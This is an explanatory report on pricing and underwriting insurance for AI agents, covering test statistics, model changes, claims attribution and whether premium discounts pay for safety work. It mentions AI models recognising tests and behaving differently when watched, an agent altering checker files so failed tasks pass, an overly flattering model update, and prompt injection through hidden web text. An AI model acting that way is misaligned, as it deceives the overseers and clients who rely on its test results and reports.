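The effect on a premium depends on which tests the model recognises as tests. The retailer's agent passed 5,000 conversations without an error, which put the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.06 percent. If it had recognised a random 20.6 percent of them, the other 3,970 would still be fair tests, the upper bound would rise to about 0.08 percent, and the premium would go up by about a quarter. But if it had recognised exactly the scenarios in which it would otherwise have misbehaved, such as an unguarded chance to issue itself credit, the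 5,000 passes would provide almost no evidence about that kind of failure.

Ordinary mistakes probably depend less on whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. A chatbot with the wrong returns policy in its documents will give the wrong answer either way. Test recognition is therefore a bigger concern when insurers price cover for agents that can act against instructions than when they price accuracy warranties.

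Testers can make models less likely to recognise a test by using conversations copied from real logs, with the same tools and untidy formatting, but they can't be sure models will never recognise one. Researchers can count the cases where a model mentions that it is being tested, for example in its written reasoning, but a model could adjust its behaviour without mentioning the test.

### How testers count cheating

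Two honest testers can give the same system different scores. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own, reported in June 2026 that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it treated attempts in which the model cheated.

Suppose an accounting agent gets 100 test tasks. It completes 70 properly, fails 15, and gets the other 15 accepted by altering the file that the checking software reads. Its score is 85 percent if the tester counts those 15 as successes, 70 percent if they count as failures, and 82 percent if the tester excludes them. Someone comparing models' skill might reasonably choose any of the three scores. An insurer should count the 15 altered results as failures, and probably as the most worrying ones, because a client whose agent falsifies a reconciliation may not find out until an audit.

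An underwriter who receives only a percentage can't tell which rule the tester used. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI developers, says that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of an evaluation, whether its conclusions apply more widely, or whether anyone softened or withheld bad results. The paper proposes giving auditors access to confidential records. That would suit a firm that sells audits, and two of the paper's many authors work for AIUC, but an insurer can ask for such records without adopting the whole scheme.

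### Better agents and bigger losses

A good test score can increase losses by leading a company to rely more on an AI agent. Trout and colleagues note that businesses don't deploy agents that are incapable of a task, so agents with poor scores rarely cause expensive failures. They also cite experiments that found agents' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability, which is how consistently and predictably they perform.

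Suppose a logistics company upgrades its booking agent and the failure rate falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, so the company gives the agent four times as many bookings and lets it handle shipments worth three times as much each. If the loss from each failure grows in proportion to the shipment's value, the company's annual losses will be six times higher, even though the new agent passed a harder test.

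An insurer can correct for some of this by measuring how much the agent is used and the value of what it controls, which the pricing formula already allows for. This is harder in a study of past claims. If the best-scoring agents do the riskiest work, a simple comparison could find that agents with better scores have more claims. An analyst who didn't know what each agent was doing might conclude that the test was useless, or even harmful.

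### From failures to claims

Two companies whose agents fail equally often can have very different claims. For example, one might sell to consumers who never signed a contract limiting what they can recover, while the other sells to businesses and caps its liability at a year's fees. If each agent gives 500 people the same wrong tax advice, the first company could face a class action, while the second might only refund some subscriptions. The number of users matters too, since lawyers are more interested in a small loss when it affects a million people than when it affects fifty.

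The policy wording determines which losses are insured. If a policy excludes failures of the underlying model, as Trout and colleagues recommend, a hallucination test could predict the client's losses very well and still be almost unrelated to the insurer's losses.

Researchers would also struggle to agree on the number of legal disputes. Trout and colleagues cite a count of about 800 AI lawsuits that American consumers filed in 2025, up 140 percent from the year before. For the incident index, AIUC started with 415 entries in a George Washington University database, removed duplicates, and kept the cases about generative AI and similar systems, which left 173 suits filed from 2023 to 2025. The two counts use different definitions, but a measure of harm that can vary more than fourfold is a poor basis for judging tests.

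### The study that would settle it

The most direct study would compare claims from insured companies with good scores and bad ones. Suppose certified agents have claims in 2 percent of policy-years (one policy in force for one year) and uncertified agents in 4 percent. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, and no more than a 5 percent chance of announcing one that doesn't exist. The standard formula for the number of policy-years in each group is then:

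**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two claim rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent limit on false alarms, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80 percent chance of detection. With rates of 2 and 4 percent, the formula gives about 7.85 × 0.058 ÷ 0.0004, or 1,140 policy-years in each group. Detecting smaller gaps or rarer claims takes many more policy-years.

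| Claim rate, certified and uncertified | Policy-years needed in each group | Expected claims in the whole study |
|---|---|---|
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 | 68 |
| 3% and 4% | 5,300 | 370 |
| 0.2% and 0.4% | 11,700 | 70 |

The study needs about 70 claims to detect a halving of claims, however long they take to arrive. An insurer with 200 AI clients, half of them certified, would need more than 11 years to collect 2,280 policy-years, and AIUC-1 would have gone through about 45 quarterly editions by then. Ten such insurers could collect the same number in little more than a year if they pooled their records. Trout and colleagues say that antitrust law has exceptions for sharing loss data but that insurers don't always use them, and they call the failure to pool "a choice".

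Those numbers are for how often claims occur, but insurers ultimately care about what claims cost. Costs vary enormously from claim to claim, so a difference in cost is harder to detect. If the standard deviation of a claim's cost is three times the average, detecting the same halving in dollars takes about 11,700 policy-years in each group, roughly ten times as many as detecting it in claim frequency. Claims that share a cause weaken the evidence further. If one faulty model update caused 40 of the 70 claims, researchers would learn little from those 40 claims beyond the effect of that update.

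Even a large sample wouldn't by itself separate the certificate's effect on losses from the effect of the kind of company that buys one. A better design would give every applicant the same test before its policy began, using questions the developers had never seen. The testers would withhold the scores from underwriters, who then couldn't use them to refuse clients, change prices or add exclusions. If an insurer saw the scores and rejected every low scorer, it would never find out whether low scorers cost more to insure.

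Each insurer would use the same policy wording and record how many conversations or transactions the agents handled. At the end of the year, claims staff who hadn't seen the scores would sort the incidents by type. They could reasonably start with the categories AIUC suggested to the Financial Stability Board, which cover the source of the failure, its consequences, how long it took to detect, and which control limited the damage. The categories also include near misses, which are more common than claims and would give an earlier indication of whether scores predict losses.

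Insurers could object that this design makes them ignore information they have paid for. A compromise would be to run it on policies with low limits, where a mistake in selection costs little.

A faster study could check only whether test scores match failure rates in use. An insurer would choose 30 clients' agents, record each one's failure rate in testing, and have reviewers mark 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from each agent's logs over the next month. If an agent failed in 1 percent of conversations, the margin of error would be about 0.3 percentage points either way. A test result of 0.3 percent would then be clearly too low, and a premium based on it would be less than a third of what it should be. The study would not measure what share of failures become claims, but it would not require any claims data, and an insurer could run it at renewal if its policies gave it access to the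 logs.

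## Keeping cover accurate when models, vendors or uses change

An insurance policy usually lasts a year, but a test result describes an AI system on the day of the test. During that year, a company may replace the model, rewrite its instructions or use it for a new task. Performance can also drift even if the company changes nothing, as Browne Jacobson explains. Insurers respond by re-underwriting, which means reassessing a risk that has changed, either during the policy or at renewal.

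Take the retailer whose customer-service agent handles a million conversations a year and passed 5,000 tests without a failure. AIUC certifies the agent on 10 January, and a $200,000 liability policy starts on 1 March. On 20 July, the agent moves to a new foundation model. On 18 October, the retailer lets the agent arrange instalment plans for customers. The policy comes up for renewal the following March.

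### March: what the policy insures

The test results are seven weeks old when the policy starts, but they are still sound if nothing has changed since January. If the retailer rewrote the agent's instructions in February, it should tell the insurer before then. If nothing has changed, cover holds as long as the application was accurate.

If an AI agent changes during the policy year, the effect on cover depends largely on how the policy describes the agent. Some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law. The policyholder names the model and the insurer lists it in the policy. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain. Read literally, that exclusion could apply to any agent that runs on a large language model, since even the model's developer usually can't explain why it gave a particular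 answer.

How a policy defines AI also matters. Bloomberg Law quotes one form that refers to "human-defined objectives" and another that covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy". The second would probably be safer for a retailer that plans to give its AI agent more freedom during the year.

The duty of fair presentation in English law applies before a policy starts and again at renewal. In between, policyholders normally have to report changes only if the policy requires it, and American policies mostly work the same way. No specialist AI insurer appears to have published its clause on changes. A workable clause might require notice within 14 days of any change to the AI agent's foundation model, tools, permissions or purpose, which is clearer than requiring notice of "material" changes.

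### July: a new foundation model

The retailer may not have chosen the July change, because a provider can alter a model without changing its name. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with a GPT-4o update that was excessively flattering. It later said that its tests before release had generally looked good, but that it had no specific test for flattery. Quarterly retests would probably have missed the problem too, because OpenAI quickly withdrew the update. An accuracy test might also fail to show that a chatbot gives in too easily to angry customers.

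Companies can avoid most such surprises by using a fixed, dated version of a model, and insurers could require this. But providers eventually switch those versions off. In June 2025 Anthropic told developers that it would retire Claude Opus 3 in January 2026. A company that bought a one-year policy in March 2025 for an agent running on Opus 3 would have lost the model in the policy's eleventh month, and neither the company nor the insurer could have known the date when they signed. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* advises buyers to strengthen their contracts with AI vendors, and one useful term would be several months' notice before a model changes.

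After 20 July, the retailer no longer runs the system that passed the 5,000 tests. The certificate is still valid, but AIUC's last quarterly retest, on 10 July, used the old model. The agent will handle about 225,000 conversations before the next retest, due on 10 October. Evidence about the retailer's staff, approval rules and shutdown procedures still applies. The agreed accuracy target in a performance warranty would also need to be reviewed. Mosaic sets its targets according to "the specific AI model" and the guarantee, its head of AI underwriting told The Royal Gazette.

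Under a 14-day clause, the retailer has to report the change by 3 August. If its policy covers the agent without naming a model, cover probably continues. If the policy's schedule lists only the old model, the insurer could refuse every claim arising from conversations after 20 July, including claims the old model would also have caused. The Insurance Act 2015 might not help an English policyholder, because its protection for breaches irrelevant to the loss doesn't apply to terms that define the risk as a whole. The insurer would argue that the schedule is such a term.

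Cover for model drift might not help if performance falls suddenly on the day of a model swap. Munich Re offers cover for drift, as does the Chaucer and Armilla policy, but Insurance Journal describes drift in that policy as "performance degradation over time", which doesn't fit a sudden fall well. The policy's cover for "deviations from expected AI behaviour" might fit better, but the insurer and policyholder could still disagree about what they expected from a model the insurer had never assessed.

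A fairer clause would automatically cover a replacement model for, say, 60 days while the insurer assesses it. Similarly, American car policies commonly cover a newly bought car for a short period before the owner reports it.

### How many tests it takes to see a change

The insurer now needs to know whether the new model is worse. For an agent that fails in 1 percent of conversations, it might want to notice if the rate doubles to 2 percent. The formula for comparing the claim rates of two groups of companies also works for two failure rates:

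**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98] ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300**

For the same 80 percent chance of detection and 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the tester needs about 2,300 conversations with the old model and the same number with the new one. The tester can expect about 23 failures from the old model and 46 from the new one. With only 500 conversations per model, the tester would detect the doubling in the failure rate about a quarter of the time.

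| Change in failure rate | Tests needed per round | Failures expected, old and new |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 430 | 22 and 43 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 23 and 46 |
| 1% to 1.5% | 7,700 | 77 and 116 |
| 0.05% to 0.1% | 47,000 | 24 and 47 |

A rise in the failure rate is hardest to detect for the retailer's agent because it fails so rarely. If the rate doubled from 0.05 to 0.1 percent, the agent would have 500 more failures a year, but quarterly retests of a few thousand conversations would usually miss the increase.

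Testers can sometimes use fewer tests. If the insurer only wants to know whether the new model fails more often than a fixed target of 1 percent, about 1,000 tests are enough to detect a rate of 2 percent, because the tester does not also have to measure the old model's rate. Giving both models the same questions can also reduce the number needed. About 800 questions are enough if the new model fails every question the old one failed and an equal number of others, but there is no reduction if the two models' failures are unrelated. The tester has to run this comparison before the provider retires the old model, because it requires access to both.

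Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. Suppose an insurer compares each client's agent with its starting score four times a year, and each comparison has a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly showing that the agent got worse. If the comparisons were independent, nearly one in ten clients with unchanged agents would trigger at least one false alarm during the year.

Real conversations are a cheaper source of data than simulated ones. The retailer's agent has about 2,700 a day, so a day's logs would be enough for one round at the 1 percent level. But someone still has to establish the correct answer to each question, known as the ground truth. Munich Re has clients do this so they can check how a model's performance is changing, according to Emerj, an AI research and media firm. Munich Re's assessment also covers how clients monitor and retrain their models. For a fraud detector, the ground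 truth can take weeks to arrive, because a missed fraud may only be discovered when a customer complains.

### Changing the price during the year

Suppose the tester runs 5,000 new conversations in August and the new model fails twice. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.06 percent to about 0.13 percent, and the same calculation raises the premium from $200,000 to about $420,000. But two failures are weak evidence that the agent got worse. If the old and new models were equally reliable and failed twice in total across the two rounds, both failures would fall in the second round one time in four.

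If the insurer charged the new rate from 1 September, halfway through the policy year, the retailer would owe another $110,000. A company that expects such a bill has a reason to delay reporting a change. An insurer could reduce that temptation by capping increases during the policy year and giving refunds when a change makes the agent safer.

Insurers adjust some premiums after a policy starts. In American workers' compensation insurance, they audit the employer's payroll and correct the premium if the original estimate was wrong. An insurer covering AI could do the same with the number of conversations the system handles, which is much easier to agree on than a failure rate. Many American states limit the reasons an insurer can cancel an ordinary commercial policy before it expires, though a substantial increase in risk is often a permitted reason. Non-admitted policies, which include much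 specialist cover, often fall outside those rules, so the buyer depends more on the policy's wording.

Harbor promises the closest link between changes and price, since it reassesses an agent after every change. Co-founder Jesús Santos didn't say in his interview with Exame whether an existing client would pay more immediately or only at renewal.

### September: separating the provider's fault from the retailer's

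In September the retailer discovers that its agent has been misreading dates since late July and refusing returns that customers requested in time. About 2,000 customers claim an average of $60 each, or about $120,000 in all. Whether the insurer pays may depend on what caused the mistake.

To limit accumulation risk, Trout and colleagues would exclude foundation model failures from cover, including outages, defects and hallucinations. They compare this to exclusions in business interruption insurance for losses that begin with another company's breakdown. The exclusion would reverse the usual incentives. An insured retailer would want to show that its own engineering caused a mistake, so that the insurer would pay, while the insurer would want to blame the model provider. The retailer could try to recover excluded losses from the provider, but AI suppliers often cap their liability.

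An insurer could limit accumulation risk more narrowly, for example by excluding a model failure only if the same fault affects at least a set number of its clients, or by paying all claims from one model fault out of a shared limit. The retailer would then still be covered for an isolated mistake, although it might not learn for months whether other companies had the same problem.

To decide whether the full exclusion applies, a claims adjuster could carry out three checks that Trout and colleagues describe:

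1. **Version logs.** The adjuster compares the date of the first wrong refusal with the dates of changes to the model and the agent's instructions. Here the new model arrived on 20 July, and the retailer shortened the agent's instructions on 22 July.
2. **Retrieval data.** The adjuster checks which documents the agent looked up before each answer. It found the correct returns policy every time, so an outdated document can't be the cause.
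3. **Rerun prompts.** The adjuster puts the customers' messages through the foundation model without the retailer's instructions and filters, then through the complete system.

The third check is more informative if the adjuster varies the model and the instructions separately. Suppose 200 of the disputed conversations give these results:

| Foundation model | Retailer's instructions | Wrong refusals out of 200 |
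|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 1 |
| New | Old | 4 |
| Old | New | 3 |
| New | New | 171 |

The two changes caused the problem together. The shortened instructions no longer told the agent to read dates with the day before the month. The old model usually worked this out from context, but the new one didn't. If the second row had shown 171 errors, the likely cause would have been the new model, and if the third row had shown them, it would have been the retailer's new instructions. Even the combination that failed in July gets 29 conversations right, because a model can answer the same question differently each time, so the adjuster should run each conversation several times.

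When both changes contributed to the loss, the wording of the exclusion could decide the claim. Bloomberg Law points out that exclusions for claims "arising out of" AI output are broader than exclusions for claims "for" a particular loss. An exclusion for losses "arising out of" a model failure might defeat the retailer's claim, while one that applied only when the model was the main cause probably wouldn't.

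The adjuster can run all four combinations only while the old model is available. If the provider had switched it off in August, the adjuster could have run only those with the new model. Trout and colleagues note that other evidence can disappear too, as when an agent follows malicious instructions hidden on a web page that later changes. They also expect few claims to be large enough to justify such an investigation, and a $120,000 claim might not be. They doubt that investigators will soon be able to examine a model's internal workings, because the methods are immature and providers guard their trade secrets. Trout and colleagues' exclusion is therefore enforceable only if the policy also requires the client to keep detailed logs.

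### October: a new use

On 18 October the agent starts arranging instalment plans. The 10 October retest is only eight days old, but it included no questions about credit, so it doesn't measure how often the agent misstates an interest rate. The underwriter's assumption that each claim costs $20,000 is also out of date, since mistakes about credit can lead to action by regulators as well as claims from customers.

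The retailer should report the new use before launch. If the policy covers an agent declared for "orders and returns", it still covers claims about returns but probably not claims about credit. The new service could be uncovered even if the agent is certified and runs on a model listed in the policy schedule.

An insurer that relies on retests might not find out until 10 January, and only if AIUC tests the new service. Live monitoring could reveal it much sooner. Harbor's software checks each action against the client's rules before it happens. Santos told Exame that this takes less than 100 milliseconds. If no rule covers a case, the software compares the action with what that agent and similar ones usually do. The first instalment plan would look unusual, so the software could send it to an employee, who would decide and write a new rule. Harbor wants to monitor every agent a company runs,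 according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), whereas an AIUC-1 certificate covers only the agent its owner chose. However, the software may miss mistakes that look ordinary, because refusing a $60 return is a normal action for the retailer's agent even when the date is wrong.

Model providers could also supply usage data. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers obtain, among other things:

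- which model version a client uses
- whether the provider's content filters are on, and how often they block requests
- which tools an agent uses, and how often it takes high-impact actions such as payments
- anonymised totals showing what kinds of output the client's agents produce

The version record would show the July swap on the day it happened. The totals would show the October change as conversations about credit replaced some of those about returns. None of these data would show whether the answers were right. A client might also hesitate to share records that its insurer could later use to refuse a claim, and a provider has its own stake in a claim that depends on whether its model was at fault.

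The closest working example is in cyber insurance. Google Cloud's Risk Protection Program lets customers share data about their cloud security with insurers. Munich Re was a founding partner in 2021, according to The Stack's *Beazley and Chubb join Munich Re in “risk protection program”*, and Beazley and Chubb joined in 2025. Chubb says the process starts when a broker identifies a Google Cloud customer. The customer runs a tool that checks its security, fixes the problems the tool finds and sends the report to Chubb, which quotes a price based on "use and risk posture". The programme offers discounted cover, according to SiliconANGLE's *Chubb teams with Google Cloud to modernize cyber insurance* (2025). Google Cloud, which gains customers if the programme succeeds, says HSB's involvement is meant to bring in smaller businesses.

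*Google Cloud expands Risk Protection Program across EMEA* (Wells, 2025) describes how customers can generate the reports in real time. But customers choose when to share them, and in Chubb's version they fix the problems first, so the insurer sees their security at its best and may not hear about a change six months later. The reports also cover only cloud security, so a company could get a perfect score while its chatbot misreads dates. An AI version would need to send the insurer data throughout the policy period, including data on the model and its uses.

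| Method | Model swap on 20 July | Misread dates | Instalment plans from 18 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly retest | By 10 October | By 10 October, if the test includes dates | By 10 January, if tested |
| Live monitoring of actions | At once, if the client connects the new model's records | Probably missed | First instalment plan |
| Usage data from the model provider | Same day | Missed | Probably within weeks |
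| Cloud security report | Probably missed | Missed | Probably missed |

### Renewal

The certificate's annual audit is in January, the policy's eleventh month. An insurer that prices the renewal before then would rely on a certificate for an agent with a different model and fewer powers. The retailer should ask AIUC to include instalment plans in the audit. Bloomberg Government's *Policyholders Should Negotiate to Limit AI Exclusions at Renewal* tells companies to expect increasingly detailed questions about who uses AI, how and why, and advises them to keep an inventory. If the retailer adds the dates of every model and instruction change to its inventory, it will also have much of what an adjuster needs after a claim.

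The year's records can be more useful to the underwriter than another single test. A speaker in *Demystifying AI Episode 2 Transcript* (2024), from the professional liability insurance association PLUS, says that a model's "consistency of performance" matters more to his team than its initial level. An agent that went from no failures in January to two in August and none in October may be a better risk than the August result alone suggested. If the retailer caught the date problem only because customers complained, the underwriter should worry more about the retailer's monitoring than about the model.

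Trout and colleagues suggest auditing in two rounds, with time between them for the client to fix problems. Clients that fix them keep their certification and terms, and the others pay more or lose their cover at renewal. This gives the retailer a chance to restore the missing instruction about dates before the insurer decides. Non-renewal is harsher than a price rise, because the retailer has to explain to any other insurer it applies to why it lost its cover.

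The retailer's other policies may also change. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* warns that insurers are revising cyber, technology and directors' policies separately, which can leave a loss that none of them covers. If the technology insurer adds an AI exclusion in January and the AI insurer adds a schedule in March, the retailer might have no cover for mistakes about credit.

Old conversations can also leave a gap in cover, because many liability policies apply according to when a claim is made. A customer might sue next May over advice the agent gave the previous June, when it still ran on the old model. If the renewed schedule lists only the new model, the insurer could refuse the claim. The retailer should ask the insurer to keep the old model on the schedule after the provider switches it off.

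## Whether premium discounts are large enough to pay for safety work

By its first renewal, the retailer has paid for a certificate, quarterly retests and the engineers who fixed the date problem. Its insurer can offset some of that cost by charging less for a safer agent. Trout and colleagues call these price differences a key tool for improving safety, but for most buyers of AI cover the discount is probably too small to cover the cost of the work.

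### What the work costs

AIUC estimates that certification costs five to six figures a year, which could mean anything from $10,000 to nearly $1 million. An audit for SOC 2, the report on general controls, costs $20,000 to $60,000, often every year, according to Why You Should Join, a newsletter that recommends startups to job seekers and is enthusiastic about AIUC. AIUC-1 probably costs more for the same company, because it adds thousands of simulated attacks and four rounds of tests a year.

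ISO 42001 certification and red teaming have no standard price, since auditors and testers usually quote for each job. Two testers who spend three weeks attacking an agent, at an assumed $2,000 a day each, would cost $60,000. That is a reasonable guess for a year of modest outside checking, but it excludes repairs. If the testers get the agent to refund orders that don't exist, engineers have to fix it, and their time can easily cost more than the tests.

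### What insurers offer in return

Sellers of AI insurance promise better terms for safer systems but rarely say how much better. AIUC offers better limits and retentions (the part of each loss that the policyholder bears) when an audit finds fewer problems, according to Why You Should Join. AIUC's standard lead, Emil Bender Lassen, discussed how the standard "drives insurance rate" on the Deploy Securely podcast episode *Insuring AI in an agentic future*, but the episode's summary gives no percentage. The announcement of ElevenLabs' policy doesn't mention a saving either.

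The percentages that Trout and colleagues give come from older lines of insurance. Nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40 percent depending on what engineers report about a plant's safety, according to a 2023 article by J. E. Gudgel on risk management at American nuclear plants.

Cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25 percent to companies with excellent security, such as multi-factor authentication, software that detects intruders on employees' computers, and reliable backups. Trout and colleagues cite three sources for this figure: a 2019 study of how insurers price cyber policies, led by their co-author Sasha Romanosky; a 2019 paper by Panda and others on auditing policyholders after an incident; and an announcement by the cyber insurer Coalition of premium credits for customers who use a security monitoring service. Malpractice insurers have cut premiums by 15 to 25 percent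 for anesthesiologists who adopted recommended safety practices.

A single audit is unlikely to earn an AI company a 25 percent discount. The cyber figure is the maximum discount for a whole set of controls. The nuclear figure is a difference between plants, which may not be the same as a discount. If the worst plant pays 40 percent more than the best, the best pays only about 29 percent less than the worst. Nuclear insurers also employ engineers to inspect each plant, which makes sense for a few large clients but not for thousands of small companies with chatbots.

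### The break-even premium

A discount covers the yearly cost of safety work if the premium is at least that cost divided by the discount rate. With a 25 percent discount, a $60,000 audit pays for itself within a year if the premium is at least $240,000. With a 40 percent discount, the premium has to be at least $150,000.

| Yearly cost of the work | Premium needed at 10% | At 25% | At 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
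| $20,000 | $200,000 | $80,000 | $50,000 |
| $60,000 | $600,000 | $240,000 | $150,000 |
| $250,000 | $2,500,000 | $1,000,000 | $625,000 |

The retailer pays $200,000 for its policy. A 25 percent discount would save it $50,000, which is $10,000 less than the audit costs, and a 40 percent discount would save it $80,000, which is $20,000 more. A small firm with a $15,000 premium would save $3,750 at 25 percent, which wouldn't pay for two days of one tester's time.

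Few buyers of AI cover are likely to pay a premium of $240,000. If a policy costs 1 percent of its limit, a company would have to buy $24 million of cover to reach that premium, which is nearly the most Armilla offers to one client. At 2 percent, it would need $12 million.

A discount is more likely to cover the cost of safety work that lasts. If engineers spend $60,000 on a safeguard that works for three years, the yearly cost is $20,000, and the premium at which a 25 percent discount covers it falls to $80,000. But a company that replaces its agent every eight months and has to rebuild the safeguard each time spends $90,000 a year and needs a premium of $360,000. Audits have to be repeated every year either way.

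A company could also use one certificate to get discounts on several policies. Suppose it pays $100,000 for AI cover, $200,000 for technology errors-and-omissions insurance and $300,000 for cyber insurance. A 10 percent discount on all three would save it $60,000. To get the full saving, it would need cyber and technology insurers to take AI certificates into account, and judging by their application forms, most don't yet.

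Insurers also have reason to keep discounts small. Of the retailer's $200,000 premium, $120,000 covers expected claims and the rest covers costs and profit. A 25 percent discount lowers the premium by $50,000. If the insurer's other costs stay the same, the safety work has to prevent $50,000 of claims, or 42 percent of the expected total, to keep the insurer's profit from falling. With a 40 percent discount, it would have to prevent two-thirds of expected claims. No insurer has published evidence that a certificate cuts AI claims by that much.

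Competition among insurers can shrink the reward further, because it lowers premiums and the same percentage discount is then worth less. If the break-even company's premium dropped from $240,000 to $160,000, its 25 percent discount would fall from $60,000 to $40,000 and no longer cover the audit.

Even a discount that covers the cost of a certificate may give a company no reason to do more safety work than the certificate requires. Suppose the certified retailer could spend another $100,000 a year to halve its agent's remaining failures. If the insurer sets the premium only on whether the agent is certified, the retailer saves nothing. If the premium depends on the failure rate, it could fall by up to $100,000, which would just cover the cost of the work.

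Trout and colleagues want insurers to distinguish more finely between safeguards, such as defences against prompt injection. One technique, called CaMeL, separates the user's instructions from the data an agent reads, so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of the agent. Other defences try to recognise suspicious text, and a creative attacker can get past them. An insurer that gave both kinds of defence the same discount would encourage companies to buy the cheaper one.

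### Losses the insurer would never have paid

Safety work saves an insurer money only on losses it would otherwise have paid, however well the insurer measures safety. Suppose an AI system has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, and safety work would halve that chance. The work would cut expected harm from $10 million a year to $5 million, so it is worth $5 million a year to society.

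An insurer with a $50 million limit would pay only $50 million of a $10 billion loss. If safety work halves the annual chance of that loss from 0.1% to 0.05%, the insurer's expected payment falls from $50,000 a year to $25,000. Even if the insurer passed on the whole saving, the company would receive $25,000 a year for work that reduces expected losses by $5 million a year, and the discount would cover less than half the cost of a $60,000 audit.

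The rest of the loss would fall on other people. Suppose the company has $2 billion in assets and is legally liable for all the harm:

| Who bears the loss | Share of the $10 billion | Yearly value of halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $50 million | $25,000 |
| Company, which goes bankrupt | $2 billion | $1,000,000 |
| Victims and taxpayers | $7.95 billion | $3,975,000 |

The risk to the company's own assets therefore gives it 40 times as much reason to do the work as the insurer's saving does. But the company still ignores nearly four-fifths of the harm, because it can't lose more than it has. Companies' incentives are weakest for the largest disasters. The lawyers in Bloomberg Law write that if AI causes harm on a civilisational scale, insurance "may largely become irrelevant".

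The limit matters much less for ordinary losses such as wrong refunds, but insurers don't pay for all of those either. Among businesses with cyber insurance, policies cover only 28 percent of the losses in the average breach, according to Trout and colleagues. If AI policies paid the same share, work that prevented $100,000 of expected losses a year would save the insurer $28,000 and the company $72,000. A $28,000 discount wouldn't pay for a $60,000 audit, but the discount and the company's own savings together would, and the company would get most of that benefit even without insurance.

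### Cover, limits and sales

A certificate can also earn money in ways that don't appear in the premium, such as by giving access to insurance. AIUC arranges cover for agents that have passed its certification, so its clients can't get an AIUC policy without a certificate.

In a Geneva Association survey cited by Trout and colleagues, more than 90 percent of business leaders said they needed insurance against generative AI risks, and over two-thirds were willing to pay at least 10 percent more in premiums for it. But the survey comes from an insurance industry body, and respondents could say yes without having to buy anything. An extra 10 percent is also fairly small. A company that now spends $300,000 on insurance would add $30,000, which is half the price of the audit it might need first.

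Better coverage terms can be worth more than a lower premium. Suppose a company expects one claim over $100,000 every two years, and a good audit persuades its insurer to cut the retention from $100,000 to $25,000. The company saves $75,000 on each claim, or $37,500 a year on average. A higher limit saves nothing in most years, but it can help a vendor win a customer whose contracts require, say, $10 million of cover.

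More sales are probably the largest reward for safety work at companies that sell AI to other businesses. If a vendor keeps 70 percent of its revenue after the cost of serving customers, one extra contract worth $86,000 a year pays for a $60,000 audit within a year. Closing a $1 million annual contract one month sooner pays for nearly all of it. ElevenLabs, with $330 million in recurring annual revenue, takes in $60,000 in about an hour and a half.

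The evidence that certificates bring in customers comes mostly from people who benefit from saying so. In AIUC's announcement, ElevenLabs' co-founder Mati Staniszewski said that certification gives the company's partners the "AI insurance coverage they need". AIUC added that Fortune 500 procurement teams increasingly demand outside validation from AI vendors. AIUC sells that validation, and ElevenLabs gains if its customers trust the certificate. Neither of the two ElevenLabs employees quoted mentioned a lower premium, which suggests that they, at least, see certification mainly as a way to reassure customers.

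The newsletter Why You Should Join reports that an AIUC-1 certificate helped Ada, which sells AI for customer service, unblock a deployment with one of the world's largest social media platforms. It doesn't name the platform or say what else the platform asked for. It also reports that 29 percent of vendors have lost a deal because they lacked a compliance certificate, and that 72 percent have undergone an audit specifically to win a client. Those figures concern compliance in general, and the newsletter doesn't identify the survey behind them. They make it plausible that AI certificates will matter to buyers, but don't show that they already do.

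A certified vendor's advantage probably won't last. Why You Should Join predicts that once a chatbot company wins a major contract by showing an AIUC-1 certificate, its competitors will have to get one or risk losing later bids. The certificate would then become a requirement for entering the market. Careless vendors would have a strong reason to meet the minimum standard, but no vendor would have much reason to exceed it if customers see only a pass.

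Customers also ask mainly about harms that would affect them. A bank buying a voice agent wants to know whether the agent will misquote an interest rate, but it has much less reason to ask whether a criminal could use the vendor's technology to imitate someone's mother.

### Who receives the reward

Most buyers of AI insurance don't build the underlying models. Trout and colleagues find that demand comes mostly from technology providers, companies with private equity or venture capital investors, and professional sectors such as finance, law and medicine. These companies can earn better terms by adding filters, limiting payments and supervising their agents, but they generally can't retrain the model or change how its developer tests it.

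Insurers could still influence developers by charging less to clients who choose safer models. If the retailer saved $10,000 a year by switching providers, and thousands of other companies did too, developers would have a commercial reason to compete on safety. However, Trout and colleagues recommend that policies exclude failures of the underlying model. This exclusion would protect insurers from accumulation risk, but it would also give them little reason to reward the retailer for choosing a safer model, so they would lose much of their influence over developers.

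The company that does the safety work may not be the one that holds the policy. Suppose a vendor spends $60,000 to certify its agent, and 100 customers each save $2,000 on insurance as a result. The customers save $200,000 in total, but the vendor receives none of that unless it can raise its prices or win more business.

### The largest developers

Insurance discounts offer the least to the companies that could cause the most harm, because the available cover is tiny next to their potential liabilities. The biggest AI companies could face liabilities of tens and perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars, according to specialist AI insurers quoted in an October 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Hindustan Times. Those insurers profit from alarm about the risk, but even if they exaggerated tenfold and the liability were $2 billion, Munich Re's $50 million limit would cover only 2.5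 percent of it.

Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's insurance brokerage, told the newspaper that there was "too little capacity" for every aspect of the risk created by the AI boom, though this was changing. The developers also have ordinary general liability and cyber policies, but brokers and insurers think AI claims could exceed the limits on those policies. Section 230, an American law, shields websites from liability for much of what their users post. Moody's Analytics warns that it may be less useful to AI companies because their systems help create the content.

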